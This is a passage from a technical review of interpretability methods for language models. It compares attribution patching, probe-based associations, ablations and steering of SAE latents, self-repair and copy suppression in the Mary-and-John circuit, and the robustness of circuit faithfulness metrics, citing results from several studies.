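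To test a component's proposed function, the prediction has to follow from that function. The bracket models have separate outputs for the current bracket's type and the nesting depth. If a head counts depth, ablating it should lower the probability the model assigns to the correct depth and leave its predictions of bracket type largely unchanged. Ablating a head that only helped identify the bracket type would give a different result.

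The identity is still useful for checking an experiment, because integrated gradients with enough points on the path should reproduce the measured effect of each patch almost exactly. In Zhang and Wang's tests on Pythia-410M, the error on factual statements was still 63.9% with ten points. On the names task it was 17.3% with ten points and 18.5% with 35, so adding points didn't help. This suggests that some of the error has a cause other than curvature, such as a difference between the patch they measured and the path they used for the slopes. If so, part of the error reported for attribution patching has the same cause.

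### Matching the estimate to the intervention

Even without curvature, an estimate can have the wrong direction if it was calculated for a different intervention from the one the researcher carries out. Suppose a connection carries a signal of 0.8, its average signal is 1.0, and the output measure rises one for one with the signal. Setting the signal to zero lowers the measure by 0.8, but setting it to its average raises the measure by 0.2. An attribution score calculated for setting the signal to zero therefore has the wrong direction for setting it to its average.

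In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) measured how much this matters in a model of the fruit fly's visual system. The model's wiring follows the real anatomy, with 604 types of connection between kinds of cell. Dhawan intervened on every type in each of ten trained versions of the model and measured two responses to moving patterns. The main intervention replaced a connection's signal with its average over other videos. The attribution scores could then be compared with the measured effects for all the connections.

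| Method | Replacement assumed by the score | Rank correlation with measured effects | Share of the true top 20 found in the method's top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | Zero | 0.13 | 48.5% |
| Attribution patching | Average | 0.87 | 65.5% |
| Integrated gradients | Zero | 0.06 | 44.0% |
| Integrated gradients | Average | 0.48 | 50.5% |

Computing scores for the right replacement greatly improved the rank correlation over all connections but helped less in finding the most important ones. Dhawan also calculated the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen top-20 connection above one outside the top 20. For attribution patching, this probability rose only from 0.933 to 0.970. Scores built for the wrong intervention can therefore still produce a useful short list, but they predict individual effects poorly.

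Integrated gradients did worse than attribution patching here because Dhawan's version changed all 604 connections together, while the real interventions changed one at a time. The identity therefore applies to the combined effect of all the changes, not to the effect of each one. Suppose the output measure is *x* × *y*, with both signals equal to 1. Setting *x* to zero lowers the measure by 1, and the slope at the starting point predicts this exactly, but integrated gradients along a path that takes both signals to zero together gives each of them −½.

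Dhawan also checked whether the methods tend to miss inhibitory connections, which reduce the activity of the cells they reach. Even with the right replacement, some connections in the true top 20 fell outside a method's top 40. Integrated gradients missed 127 of these connections, of which 44.1% were inhibitory, and attribution patching missed 72, of which 50.0% were. Inhibitory connections made up 43–46% of the true top 20s, so neither method missed them noticeably more often than others. An inhibitory connection can still support the behaviour by silencing a cell that would otherwise suppress it.

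## Feature-discovery scores: association and intervention

Feature-discovery scores rank SAE latents by how their activity varies with a behaviour, without using the model's equations as attribution patching does. Even a strong association can wrongly predict the effect of an intervention. For example, a latent may be more active when the model answers correctly, but amplifying it may not make correct answers more likely.

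### From an association to a prediction

Researchers measure association in many ways. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025), in *CorrSteer*, correlated each latent's activation during the answer with whether the answer was correct. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, tested whether a latent tends to be more active on wrong answers than on right ones. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) describes methods that compare activations on two contrasting sets of prompts.

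A latent that predicts a behaviour well may still be a poor way to control it. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, found latents that reliably predicted incorrect code. Steering could correct some errors, but it also broke some code that had been correct.

To compare associations with interventions, Guo and colleagues turn each association into a numerical prediction. A latent's score is how far the model's activation at the last token of the prompt extends along the latent's direction. They fit a straight line, which is a simple probe, relating the output measure to this score across prompts. The probe-implied change is the line's slope multiplied by the average change that an intervention makes to the score. For example, if the log-probability of the answer is 0.3 higher on average when the score is 1 higher, raising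 the score by 2 has a probe-implied change of +0.6. The slope always has the same sign as the correlation between the score and the output measure, so both predict the same direction of change.

### Why observation does not fix the direction

In an example from Guo and colleagues, a model's activation has two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which are equal on every prompt, so the activation is *H* = (*X*, *X*), where *X* varies from prompt to prompt. The output measure is *F* = *x*₂.

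*F* is 1 higher whenever *x*₁ is 1 higher, so a probe that reads *x*₁ has a slope of 1 and predicts that adding 1 to *x*₁ will raise *F* by 1. The intervention changes the activation to (*X* + 1, *X*). Since *F* depends only on *x*₂, the true effect is 0.

The same observations are also compatible with an effect in either direction. Consider the family of output measures

*F*ₜ = *x*₂ + *t*(*x*₁ − *x*₂).

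The term in brackets is zero on every observed prompt, so all members of the family give the same outputs there. But adding 1 to *x*₁ changes *F*ₜ by *t*, which could be +1, −1 or any other number. No correlation, significance test or probe can distinguish these cases, because they produce identical data.

The general result works in the same way. Let *V* contain every combination of the differences between observed activations. Choose a vector ζ at right angles to everything in *V*, choose one observed activation *a*, and define a second response function

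*G*(*x*) = *F*(*x*) + ζ · (*x* − *a*).

For any observed activation *x*, the difference *x* − *a* lies in *V*, so the added term is zero and *G* equals *F*. Adding the same vector δ to every activation changes *G* by the change in *F* plus ζ · δ. Unless δ lies in *V*, ζ can be chosen to give ζ · δ any value, so the intervention can raise one function and lower the other. In statistical terms, the observations do not identify the intervention's effect.

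The proof assumes that adding a linear term to a possible response function gives another possible one. A researcher who could rule out *G* on other grounds might still infer a direction. The result also does not apply to interventions that stay within *V*, but few did in this study. Guo and colleagues compared prompts in groups of at most 11, whose differences span at most ten dimensions. The activation at a single token position has between 768 and 4,096 dimensions. For a typical latent, over 99.9% of the steering vector's length lay outside *V*. Larger groups would span more directions, so this figure describes the study's data and not every activation the model could produce.

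This limit applies to methods that use only observed activations and outputs. A researcher with access to the weights can compute the slope of the output measure in any direction, or carry out the intervention and measure the effect.

### Three reasons a probe can be wrong

Guo and colleagues also compare the probe-implied change with the slope-based prediction, which is the one attribution patching makes, averaged over prompts. They prove that the gap between the two always splits into three parts:

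probe-implied change − slope-based prediction = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance.

For each part, the paper gives an example in which the other two are zero. The last column below adds the effect of carrying out the intervention.

| Source of the gap | Activation | Output measure | Intervention | Probe-implied change | Slope-based prediction | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
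| Stein residual | −1 or 1, equally often | *x*³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Omitted variable | (*X*, *X*) | *x*₂ | Add 1 to *x*₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit-gradient covariance | 0 or 2, equally often | *x*²/4 | Set to 0 | −½ | −1 | −½ |

The Stein residual arises because a line fitted across prompts can have a different slope from the curve at each prompt. For example, the line through the points on *x*³ at *x* = −1 and *x* = 1 has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both points. The slopes can also have opposite signs. With *x*³ − 2*x* and the same two values of *x*, the line has a slope of −1 and the curve has a slope of +1 at both points, so a small increase in *x* from either point raises the output measure despite the negative association.

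The omitted-variable term arises when another variable, like *x*₂ in the example, varies with the latent but the intervention does not change it. In a language model, this variable may be another latent or the activation at another token position.

The edit-gradient covariance matters for ablation, which makes a larger change on prompts where the latent is more active. If the model is also more sensitive on those prompts, multiplying the average change by the average slope underestimates the size of the effect. In the last example, the average change is −1 and the average slope is ½, so their product is −½. But the whole change happens where the slope is 1, so the slope-based prediction is −1. Steering adds the same vector on every prompt, so the covariance is zero.

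In that example, the probe happens to predict the true effect correctly, while the slope-based prediction is twice as large as it should be because of curvature. The formula explains why the two predictions differ, but only real interventions can show which is more accurate.

### Ablating single latents

Guo and colleagues ran such interventions on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE at one layer of each. The eleven tasks included naming capital cities, giving antonyms, adding numbers and choosing between Mary and John. They used 7,063 prompts to select latents, using an importance score that allows for correlations among latents, and measured effects on 1,755 other prompts. The output measure was the log-probability of the correct answer, in standard deviations for the task.

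They fitted each probe only to prompts with the same task, answer and length. In a probe fitted to a whole task, differences in answer and prompt length accounted for 63–82% of the slope for the median latent.

To test the predictions, they ablated one latent at a time at every position except the first. They scored each prompt separately, leaving out cases where the effect was exactly zero, and gave every task equal weight.

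| Model | Slope-based prediction had the right sign | Probe had the right sign |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% |

The probe's scores are far below 50% partly because it often predicted no change, which counts as a miss here.

The probe implies no change in these cases because it reads only the last position, while ablation removes the latent wherever it is active. Suppose a latent is active on "Turkey" in "In Turkey, people commonly speak", but not on "speak". Ablating it changes the activation at "Turkey", which later layers may use to produce the answer. The score at "speak" stays the same, so the probe-implied change is zero whatever effect the ablation has on the answer.

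A separate analysis by Guo and colleagues helps distinguish silent probes, which predict little or no effect, from wrong ones. It averages over prompts and compares each probe's prediction with the slope-based prediction instead of the measured effect. The table includes only latents with a slope-based prediction above 0.001 standard deviations in size, and counts a probe as silent if its own prediction was no larger than that. A latent selected for two tasks appears twice.

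| Model | Latents | Probe silent | Opposite signs | Same sign | Agreement when not silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 41 | 17 | 11 | 13 | 54% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 175 | 68 | 26 | 81 | 76% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 311 | 131 | 74 | 106 | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21 | 1 | 3 | 17 | 85% |
| All | 548 | 217 | 114 | 217 | 66% |

Of the 217 silent cases, 213 involved latents that were never active at the last position. In Llama, only one latent was silent on average, although the probe scored 35% when each prompt counted separately. A latent that is active at the last position on only some prompts can have a clear average prediction and still be silent on the rest.

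When Guo and colleagues averaged each latent's score over every position in the prompt, the share of latents whose probe could not register the ablation fell from 9–53%, depending on the model, to at most 2%. But the probe and the slope-based prediction still had opposite signs for 17–54% of latents.

### Steering where the probe reads

Steering at the last position gives the probe a fairer test, because the intervention changes the same score the probe uses. Guo and colleagues steered two groups of latents, those selected by the importance score and those with the largest probe slopes. They set each latent's steering strength to its highest activation on the evaluation prompts. The ranges below cover the four models.

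| How the latents were chosen | Slope-based prediction had the right sign | Probe had the right sign |
|---|---|---|
| Importance score | 95–98% | 65–83% |
| Largest probe slope | 93–98% | 50–76% |

The probe does much better here than on the ablations, though choosing latents with steep probe slopes didn't make its directions more reliable.

This comparison measures the result of steering upwards minus the result of steering downwards, divided by the distance between the two steered points. The subtraction cancels the curvature term, and this favours slope-based predictions. In the earlier example *M*(*a*) = *a* − *a*², steps of +2 and −2 from zero change the measure by −2 and −6. The difference is 4 over a distance of 4, so the measured slope is +1, as predicted, even though steering upwards lowered the measure. The 93–98% figure therefore does not measure how often a single upward push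 had the predicted direction. The ablation results don't have this problem.

The probe was also noisy, because many groups had only a few prompts. Guo and colleagues simulated the case where the true probe slope always equalled the slope-based prediction and sampling error caused every difference. The simulated disagreement rates were typically 39–45% for latents chosen by importance and 48–49% for those with the largest probe slopes. The real rates were mostly lower, so the disagreement rate alone doesn't show that the association itself was misleading.

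Latents for which both quantities differed significantly from zero provide better evidence. Among these, the signs were opposite for 27 of 141 latents (19%) in the importance group and 22 of 80 (28%) in the group with large probe slopes. In the second group, the result varied between models, from none of 15 in Gemma-2-9B to 10 of 27 in Gemma-2-2B. An association is thus some evidence of the direction of a latent's effect, but it has the wrong sign often enough that a hypothesis about the effect still needs to be tested by intervention.

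### Larger steps and sets of latents

Guo and colleagues tested how well slope-based predictions hold under stronger steering by counting the latents whose measured slope differed from the prediction by more than half the predicted value. At a steering strength of one maximum activation, 4–24% of latents exceeded this threshold, depending on the model and how the latents were chosen. At five times that strength, 39–74% did.

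Those failures are errors in size, and the predicted direction can still be right. In a separate series of steps, scaled to the ordinary variation in each latent's score, the predicted direction was still right at ten standard deviations for 712 of 756 latents chosen by importance and for 379 of 380 latents with large probe slopes.

Choosing the most effective latent was harder. Guo and colleagues checked whether the latent with the steepest predicted slope also had the largest measured slope in 28 combinations of model and task. It did in all 28 at one standard deviation, in 16 at one maximum activation, and in only 5 at five maximum activations, little better than the 3.3 expected from choosing at random.

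Ablating several latents together can also reverse a prediction. On the prompt "Italy's most widely spoken language is", Gemma-2-9B gives "Italian" a probability of 0.622. Guo and colleagues ablated two single latents and two sets of ten, and predicted each set's effect by adding the predictions for its latents.

| Ablated latents | Predicted change (standard deviations) | Measured change |
|---|---|---|
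| Top latent by importance | +0.0007 | −0.0002 |
| One latent chosen by slope | +0.019 | +0.017 |
| Ten chosen by importance | +0.176 | −0.142 |
| Ten chosen by slope | +0.316 | −0.066 |

Both sets should have made "Italian" more likely, but they lowered its probability to 0.562 and 0.593. The effect of the top latent by importance also has the wrong sign, but it is small enough to fall within a sensible band around zero and count as no change.

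Ablating the sets changed the activation five to six times more than ablating the single latent chosen by slope, so curvature had more influence. Latents can also interact, for instance when one compensates for the removal of another. In a broader analysis of set ablations, such interactions accounted for most of the prediction error in Gemma-2-9B but not in the other three models. The set predictions had the right direction on the other two prompts in this example, so the Italian case shows that reversals happen but not how often. Testing a claim about a group of latents requires ablating the whole group.

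### Results with other discovery methods

Patel and colleagues found latents in Llama-3.1-8B that were more active on confident wrong answers than on confident right ones. If these latents caused mistakes, suppressing them should have improved accuracy. Suppressing 137 of them one at a time changed accuracy by an average of −0.03 percentage points, and 68% had almost no effect. In Gemma-2-9B, the average change over 195 latents was −0.01 points. Some of the original associations may have arisen by chance, because Patel and colleagues tested thousands of latents without correcting for the number of tests.

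Cho and colleagues tested directional predictions based on both positive and negative correlations. In Gemma-2-2B, they found the latent in each layer whose activation correlated most positively with success, and added the directions of all these latents to the model's activations. Scores rose on all seven benchmarks. They then subtracted the directions of the latents with the most negative correlations, which should also have raised scores. Scores rose slightly on four benchmarks, but accuracy fell from 14.0% to 0.7% on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, and from 75.4% to 12.2% on a test of social bias.

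Cho and colleagues suggest that the negatively correlated latents are often inactive when the model is right. An SAE latent's activation can't go below zero, so subtracting its direction when it is inactive shifts the model's activation without removing anything the latent contributed. Suppressing the latent only where it is active might have a different effect.

Even a positive correlation did not reliably predict that steering with a single latent would help. One version of the method keeps a layer's latent only if steering with it improves performance on validation questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, 24 of 31 latents passed this test on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, but only 5 passed on MMLU-Pro.

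Slopes can also mislead if they leave out how active a latent is. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B to give false answers about whether statements were true. They ranked SAE latents by how well each latent's direction matched a probe for truth, and separately by the average absolute slope of the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only about 12% of the top latents appeared in both rankings.

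| Sixteen latents ablated | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Closest match to the probe | 6.1% |
| Largest slope | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.8% |

The weak result for slopes is compatible with Guo and colleagues' findings because the two studies used slopes differently. Attribution patching multiplies the slope by the change in activation. Tiwari and colleagues ranked latents by the slope alone, so a latent could rank highly even if it was rarely active and ablating it would change almost nothing.

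The rankings also used absolute values, so latents with opposite effects could be in the same set. Ablating the top 96 of the 126 latents shared by both rankings flipped 31% of answers, but ablating all 126 flipped only 10%, because the lowest-ranked ones pushed the output the other way.

Testing each latent's effect during selection is a practical alternative. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, first list the tokens that a latent's direction should promote according to the model's output weights. They then amplify the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and check whether the most favoured of those tokens becomes more likely. This simple directional test takes one run of the model per latent. Discarding latents that scored below 0.1 raised the average result on a steering benchmark from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer of Gemma-2-9B, and from 0.387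 to 0.470 at another.

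## Circuit claims: components that oppose the output

A circuit claim assigns roles to many components, and some of these roles oppose each other. The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for the Mary and John task includes heads that copy the right name to the output, heads that make that name less likely, and heads that take over the copying when others stop. Removing one component therefore changes what others do, which makes the direction of the effect harder to predict.

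### Three kinds of name mover

In the experiment that identified the three name movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, Wang and colleagues also found two heads that work against the right name. (The first number is the layer, counting from 0, and the second is the head.) When they replaced the direct contribution of head 10.7 or head 11.10 with its value on a sentence about other people, the logit difference rose instead of falling. They called these two heads negative name movers.

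The heads' weights support both the "name mover" and "negative name mover" labels. Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended to a single name, and checked whether that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most. The name was in the top five more than 95% of the time for each name mover, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they reversed the sign of the output, the negative name movers scored 98% and an average head scored 12%. A negative name mover therefore reads the same name as a name mover but lowers its logit.

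Wang and colleagues then ablated all three name movers together, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had changed their contributions, which compensated for the loss. They gave the name "backup name movers" to the eight heads with the largest direct effects after the ablation, excluding heads that already had another role.

| Role | Predicted effect of removing the head from the intact model | Predicted effect after removing the name movers | Measured direct contribution |
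|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | Logit difference falls | – | Strongly positive |
| Negative name mover | Logit difference rises | Rises, but by less | Negative at first; after the name movers were removed, weaker for both heads and positive for 10.7 |
| Backup name mover | Little change | Logit difference falls | Small at first, large after the name movers were removed |

Head 10.7 thus went further than its role predicts and began to support the right name. The backup label also covers heads that behave differently. Four of the eight closely resembled name movers, two copied both names equally, and one copied the wrong name more than the right one. Wang and colleagues chose these heads for their effects after the ablation, so those effects can't be used to test the label.

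The heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name provide a better test of direction. They send two signals, one for the position of the first "John" and one for the name itself. Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from sentences where one or both signals differed, and measured the logit difference.

| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
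|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing either signal lowers the logit difference, and reversing both makes the model prefer "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". General damage would have pushed the difference towards zero, so it can't explain this result.

The circuit also implies a prediction about new sentences. If the model finds the answer by looking for the name that occurs only once, repeating "Mary" should make errors more likely. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time instead of 0.7%. Adding a sentence about John instead left the difference at 3.64, so the extra text alone does not explain the drop.

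### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) suggests why a model would contain a head that works against the right answer. The paper studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found that it corrects a common mistake. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict another "love". The head detects this prediction, attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely.

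McDougall and colleagues tested how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains by removing everything else the head does. This changed the output distribution, measured by KL divergence, 23.1% as much as removing the head's direct contribution entirely. Copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of the effect by this measure.

In the Mary and John task, the right answer is a repeated word, so the head suppresses it. On web text, the head improves the model's predictions overall, so the claim that it opposes the right answer is false there on average.

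Copy suppression also explains part of why ablating the name movers lowers the logit difference less than expected. Suppose the name movers raise the logit difference by 3 and a negative head lowers it by 1 in response. Without the name movers, the model no longer favours "Mary", so the negative head has nothing to suppress. The logit difference therefore falls by 2 instead of 3. Researchers call this kind of compensation by later components "self-repair".

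McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers and measured how much each later head's direct contribution changed. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total change across all later heads. That is a share of the compensation on this one task, not of everything the name movers had contributed.

While the name movers are copying "Mary", backup heads attend less to the name and negative heads attend more to it. Once the name movers stop, the backup heads promote "Mary" more and the negative heads suppress it less, so both compensate by raising the logit difference. The explanation of the backup heads is incomplete. Removing the part of the name movers' output that directly promotes "Mary" hardly changed how most backup heads responded, so they must be reacting to something else in that output.

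Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. But McDougall and colleagues also found a weaker form of copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout.

### Direct contribution and total effect

A head can affect the answer by writing to the output or by changing what later components write. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) calls the effect of the first the direct effect. Ablation measures the total effect, which also includes later components' responses.

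In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit of the correct token. If nothing else responded, ablating the head would lower that logit by about 0.5. The logit actually falls by 0.2, so the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. (This assumes that the replacement output contributes almost nothing, which is usually true when it comes from an unrelated text.)

The total effect of ablating this head depends on how much the later components compensate.

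| Later components' response | Change in the correct logit | Does "ablation lowers the logit" hold? |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −0.8 | Yes, and the effect is larger than the direct contribution |
| 0 | −0.5 | Yes |
| +0.3 | −0.2 | Yes, but the effect is smaller |
| +0.5 | 0 | No, the effect disappears |
| +0.7 | +0.2 | No, the direction is reversed |

Rushing and Nanda call the first case downstream breakage, because the later components got worse. They measured the other cases in several families of models on ordinary text. For many heads in the later layers, the components after them offset only part of the loss on average. The compensation varied enormously between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's direct effect, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction. They don't report how often this happened.

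Compensation that cancels a fixed share of the lost signal, such as 40%, can shrink an effect but never reverse it. A reversal requires compensation that can outgrow the head's own contribution. One source is the normalisation step before the output, which divides the residual stream by a number *S* proportional to its length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number *S*′ and everything that remains counts for more. If nothing else responds,

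change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the correct logit is 10 and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. Removing a direct effect of 0.5 changes the logit by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. Removing a direct effect of 0.15 changes it by 0.200 − 0.153 = +0.047, which is the wrong direction for a supporting head. The boost from rescaling depends mostly on what the rest of the model contributes, so the sign is more likely to reverse for small supporting heads. Measuring a logit difference doesn't remove the problem, because the same scaling enlarges differences between logits.

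The choice of ablation also affects the results. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect, *S*/*S*′ was above 1 in 91% of cases with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head in the same model's last layer, zero ablation could raise the correct logit even where the head supported it. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of the self-repair they measured.

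A hypothesis about what a head writes implies a direction for its direct contribution. It implies the same direction for the total effect only if later components don't overcompensate. Researchers also need to define "direct", because usage varies. Wang and colleagues let MLP blocks respond to the change in a head's output and froze only the other attention heads, while Rushing and Nanda's direct effect excludes effects that pass through either.

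### Ablation as a dose

An ordinary ablation gives one measurement with a component's signal and one without it, so it can't show whether a later component switches on when the signal disappears or responds in proportion to how much of it remains. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) distinguished these possibilities in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* by varying the signal in steps.

They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed in one detail, which made one true and the other false. In each model, one or two neurons, the "core", carried 53–57% of the total effect on the verdict. If a core neuron's activation is *a* on one statement and *a*′ on its partner, a dose of λ sets it to

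(*a* + *a*′)/2 + λ(*a* − *a*′)/2.

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between its activations on the two statements, and −1 sets it to its activation on the other statement, which fully reverses the signal. For example, if the activations are 5 and 1, these doses set the neuron to 5, 3 and 1. Zero ablation corresponds to a dose of −1.5 in this case, because 3 + 2 × (−1.5) = 0. If the activations are 5 and 4, it corresponds to −9. The same ablation can therefore go slightly past full reversal on one pair and far past it on another.

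At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured what later units contributed to the verdict. These units were neurons, attention-head channels and similar parts, each of which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream. A unit's contribution *E* is the output measure (the logits of the right verdict's words minus those of the wrong one's) minus the same measure after the unit takes its value from the partner statement. A positive *E* means that the unit supports the right verdict. The proposed law is

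*E*(λ) = own + γλ.

The intercept, own, is the unit's contribution when the core is neutral, and the slope γ is how strongly the unit responds to the core's signal. A unit with a negative slope is a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the core's signal is removed, while one with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the signal on. Ahmad and colleagues let each unit's intercept differ between true and false statements but required its slope to be the same for both.

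| Model | Units tested | Clear slope | Counterweights | Relays | Variance explained at new doses (*R*²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 20 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | 17 | 14 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 23 | 19 | 11 | 8 | 0.65 |
| All | 81 | 68 | 52 | 16 | – |

Ahmad and colleagues count 68 of the 81 units as following the law, but their criterion was a slope reliably different from zero, which doesn't establish that the response is linear. Seven of the other 13 had slopes indistinguishable from zero, and six narrowly missed the threshold. The large majority of the units studied were counterweights, but this may not be typical of these models, because the study selected units whose output vectors promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity.

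The last column gives the evidence for a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then measured the contributions at ½ and −½. The median error was 9% of the unit's range. This makes a sudden switch unlikely for most of these units, since a switch would not produce evenly spaced responses.

The responses still curve slightly. At the new doses, straight segments joining neighbouring measurements had about a quarter of the line's squared error, and a quadratic curve had about a sixth. For one strong counterweight in Mistral, the line fitted the responses at the original doses reasonably well but predicted those at the new doses no better than their average would have. Beyond full reversal, the responses level off and the law no longer holds. The main experiment covers only one kind of question, with the answer read from a single token.

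The weights partly predicted the slopes. Units whose input weights were better aligned with the core's output tended to have larger slopes, with a rank correlation of 0.73. But this alignment score has no sign, so it can't predict whether a unit is a counterweight or a relay.

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair occurs when opposition already present in the intact model is released. Rushing and Nanda had thought a single explanation unlikely. The two studies also disagree about the role of normalisation, which explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked. Differences between the interventions may explain part of the disagreement, because reversing a neuron's signal doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream vector the way deleting a head often does.

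### A role depends on the other components

Under this law, a component can oppose the output in one condition and support it in another. Suppose a unit has own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5.

| Dose λ | Core's signal | Unit's contribution, 0.5 − 1.5λ | Effect of replacing the unit's activation with its partner value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intact | −1.0 | Output measure rises by 1.0 |
| ⅓ | Reduced to a third | 0 | No change |
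| 0 | Neutral | +0.5 | Output measure falls by 0.5 |
| −1 | Fully reversed | +2.0 | Output measure falls by 2.0 |

The unit opposes the verdict in the intact model but supports it after the core is reversed, so two people who each tested only one of these conditions would reach opposite conclusions, both correct for their own experiment. About a third of the 68 fitted lines in Ahmad and colleagues' data change sign in this way between the intact model and full reversal.

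They also tested the law on the Mary and John circuit, using name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Ten of the circuit's heads are in later layers, where they can respond. Seven of these had clear slopes and nearly linear responses, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. The third name mover, 10.0, was among the seven, so a head can copy the right name and also compensate for other heads that do so.

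The other negative name mover, head 11.10, was an exception, as its contribution first fell and then rose as the core's signal weakened. When Ahmad and colleagues changed head 10.7 along with the core, 11.10's response became nearly linear and its slope went from −0.07 to −0.27. Head 10.7 had been absorbing much of the change before it reached 11.10.

Unlike a prediction about an isolated component, a prediction about a circuit role therefore needs to specify the condition of the other components. For example, removing head 10.7's direct contribution raises the logit difference in an otherwise intact model, but not after the name movers are ablated. The intact model is a sensible default, but researchers should say before the test if they mean something else.

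### Scoring a whole circuit

Researchers usually evaluate a circuit as a whole by its faithfulness, which is how much of the model's behaviour it reproduces. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) distinguishes four ways to test faithfulness.

| Starting run | Intervention | Expected result if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Corrupt the circuit | Performance falls |
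| Corrupted | Restore the circuit | Performance rises |
| Clean | Corrupt everything outside the circuit | Performance stays high |
| Corrupted | Restore everything outside the circuit | Performance stays low |

The first two tests predict a direction, and the last two predict no change. Wang and colleagues used the third, replacing activations outside the circuit with their averages, and recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. A high score on this test shows that the circuit's components can do the task together, but not which of them help and which oppose the answer.

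Leaving out opposing components can push the score above 100%. Suppose a model's supporting components add 5.0 to the logit difference and its opposing ones subtract 1.5, for a total of 3.5. A circuit that contains only the supporting components scores 5.0/3.5 = 143%. It favors the right answer more strongly than the model does, but it describes the model incompletely. A score above 100% means restoring everything outside the circuit would lower the logit difference. The score doesn't identify the components responsible, and some of them may oppose the answer only when the others are ablated.

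A circuit with the same omission can still get a normal score. Wang and colleagues tested a smaller circuit without the negative or backup heads, and it was about as faithful as the full circuit. Leaving out some components that raise the logit difference and others that lower it can barely change the total.

They exposed the difference with a completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compares the results. After the name movers are removed, the full model still performs well, but a circuit without backup heads has little left to copy the name. The 26-head circuit passed this test for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads. But a search for the worst cases found sets for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the original logit difference.

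Faithfulness also depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. Miller and colleagues rescored the Mary and John circuit after changing one choice at a time:

- Ablating connections between components, instead of whole components, gave much higher scores.
- Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation.
- Ablating components at every token position, instead of sparing the positions named in the circuit, also lowered the scores.

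The version that ablates connections at the specified positions is closest to the circuit Wang and colleagues described, and its median score was well above 100%. The circuit includes both negative heads, so missing negative heads are not an obvious explanation for the high score.

The score also depends on whether we average the logit differences before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose the logit difference on one prompt is 4.0 in the full model and 3.0 in the circuit, and on another it is 0.5 in the model and 1.5 in the circuit. Averaging first gives 2.25/2.25 = 100%. Scoring each prompt first gives 75% and 300%, which average to 188%. Miller and colleagues found that scoring each prompt first gave much higher results for the real circuit too, with extreme values in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores for the middle half of the prompts alone spanned up to 50 percentage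 points, so an average near 100% can include prompts on which the circuit behaves very differently from the model.

A tiny transformer with a known algorithm shows why no ablation method is always right. The model calculates what share of the characters so far are "x", and one of its connections carries only information about position. The connection seems necessary under zero ablation, which deletes that information, but irrelevant under resample ablation, which replaces it with the same information from another input. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation method helps define the task a circuit has to perform.

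### Opposing components in the MIB benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a benchmark for methods that search for circuits automatically. It covers four language models and tasks that include the Mary and John sentences, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Components outside a circuit take their values from a paired input. The faithfulness of circuit *C* is

*f*(*C*) = [*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)] / [*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)],

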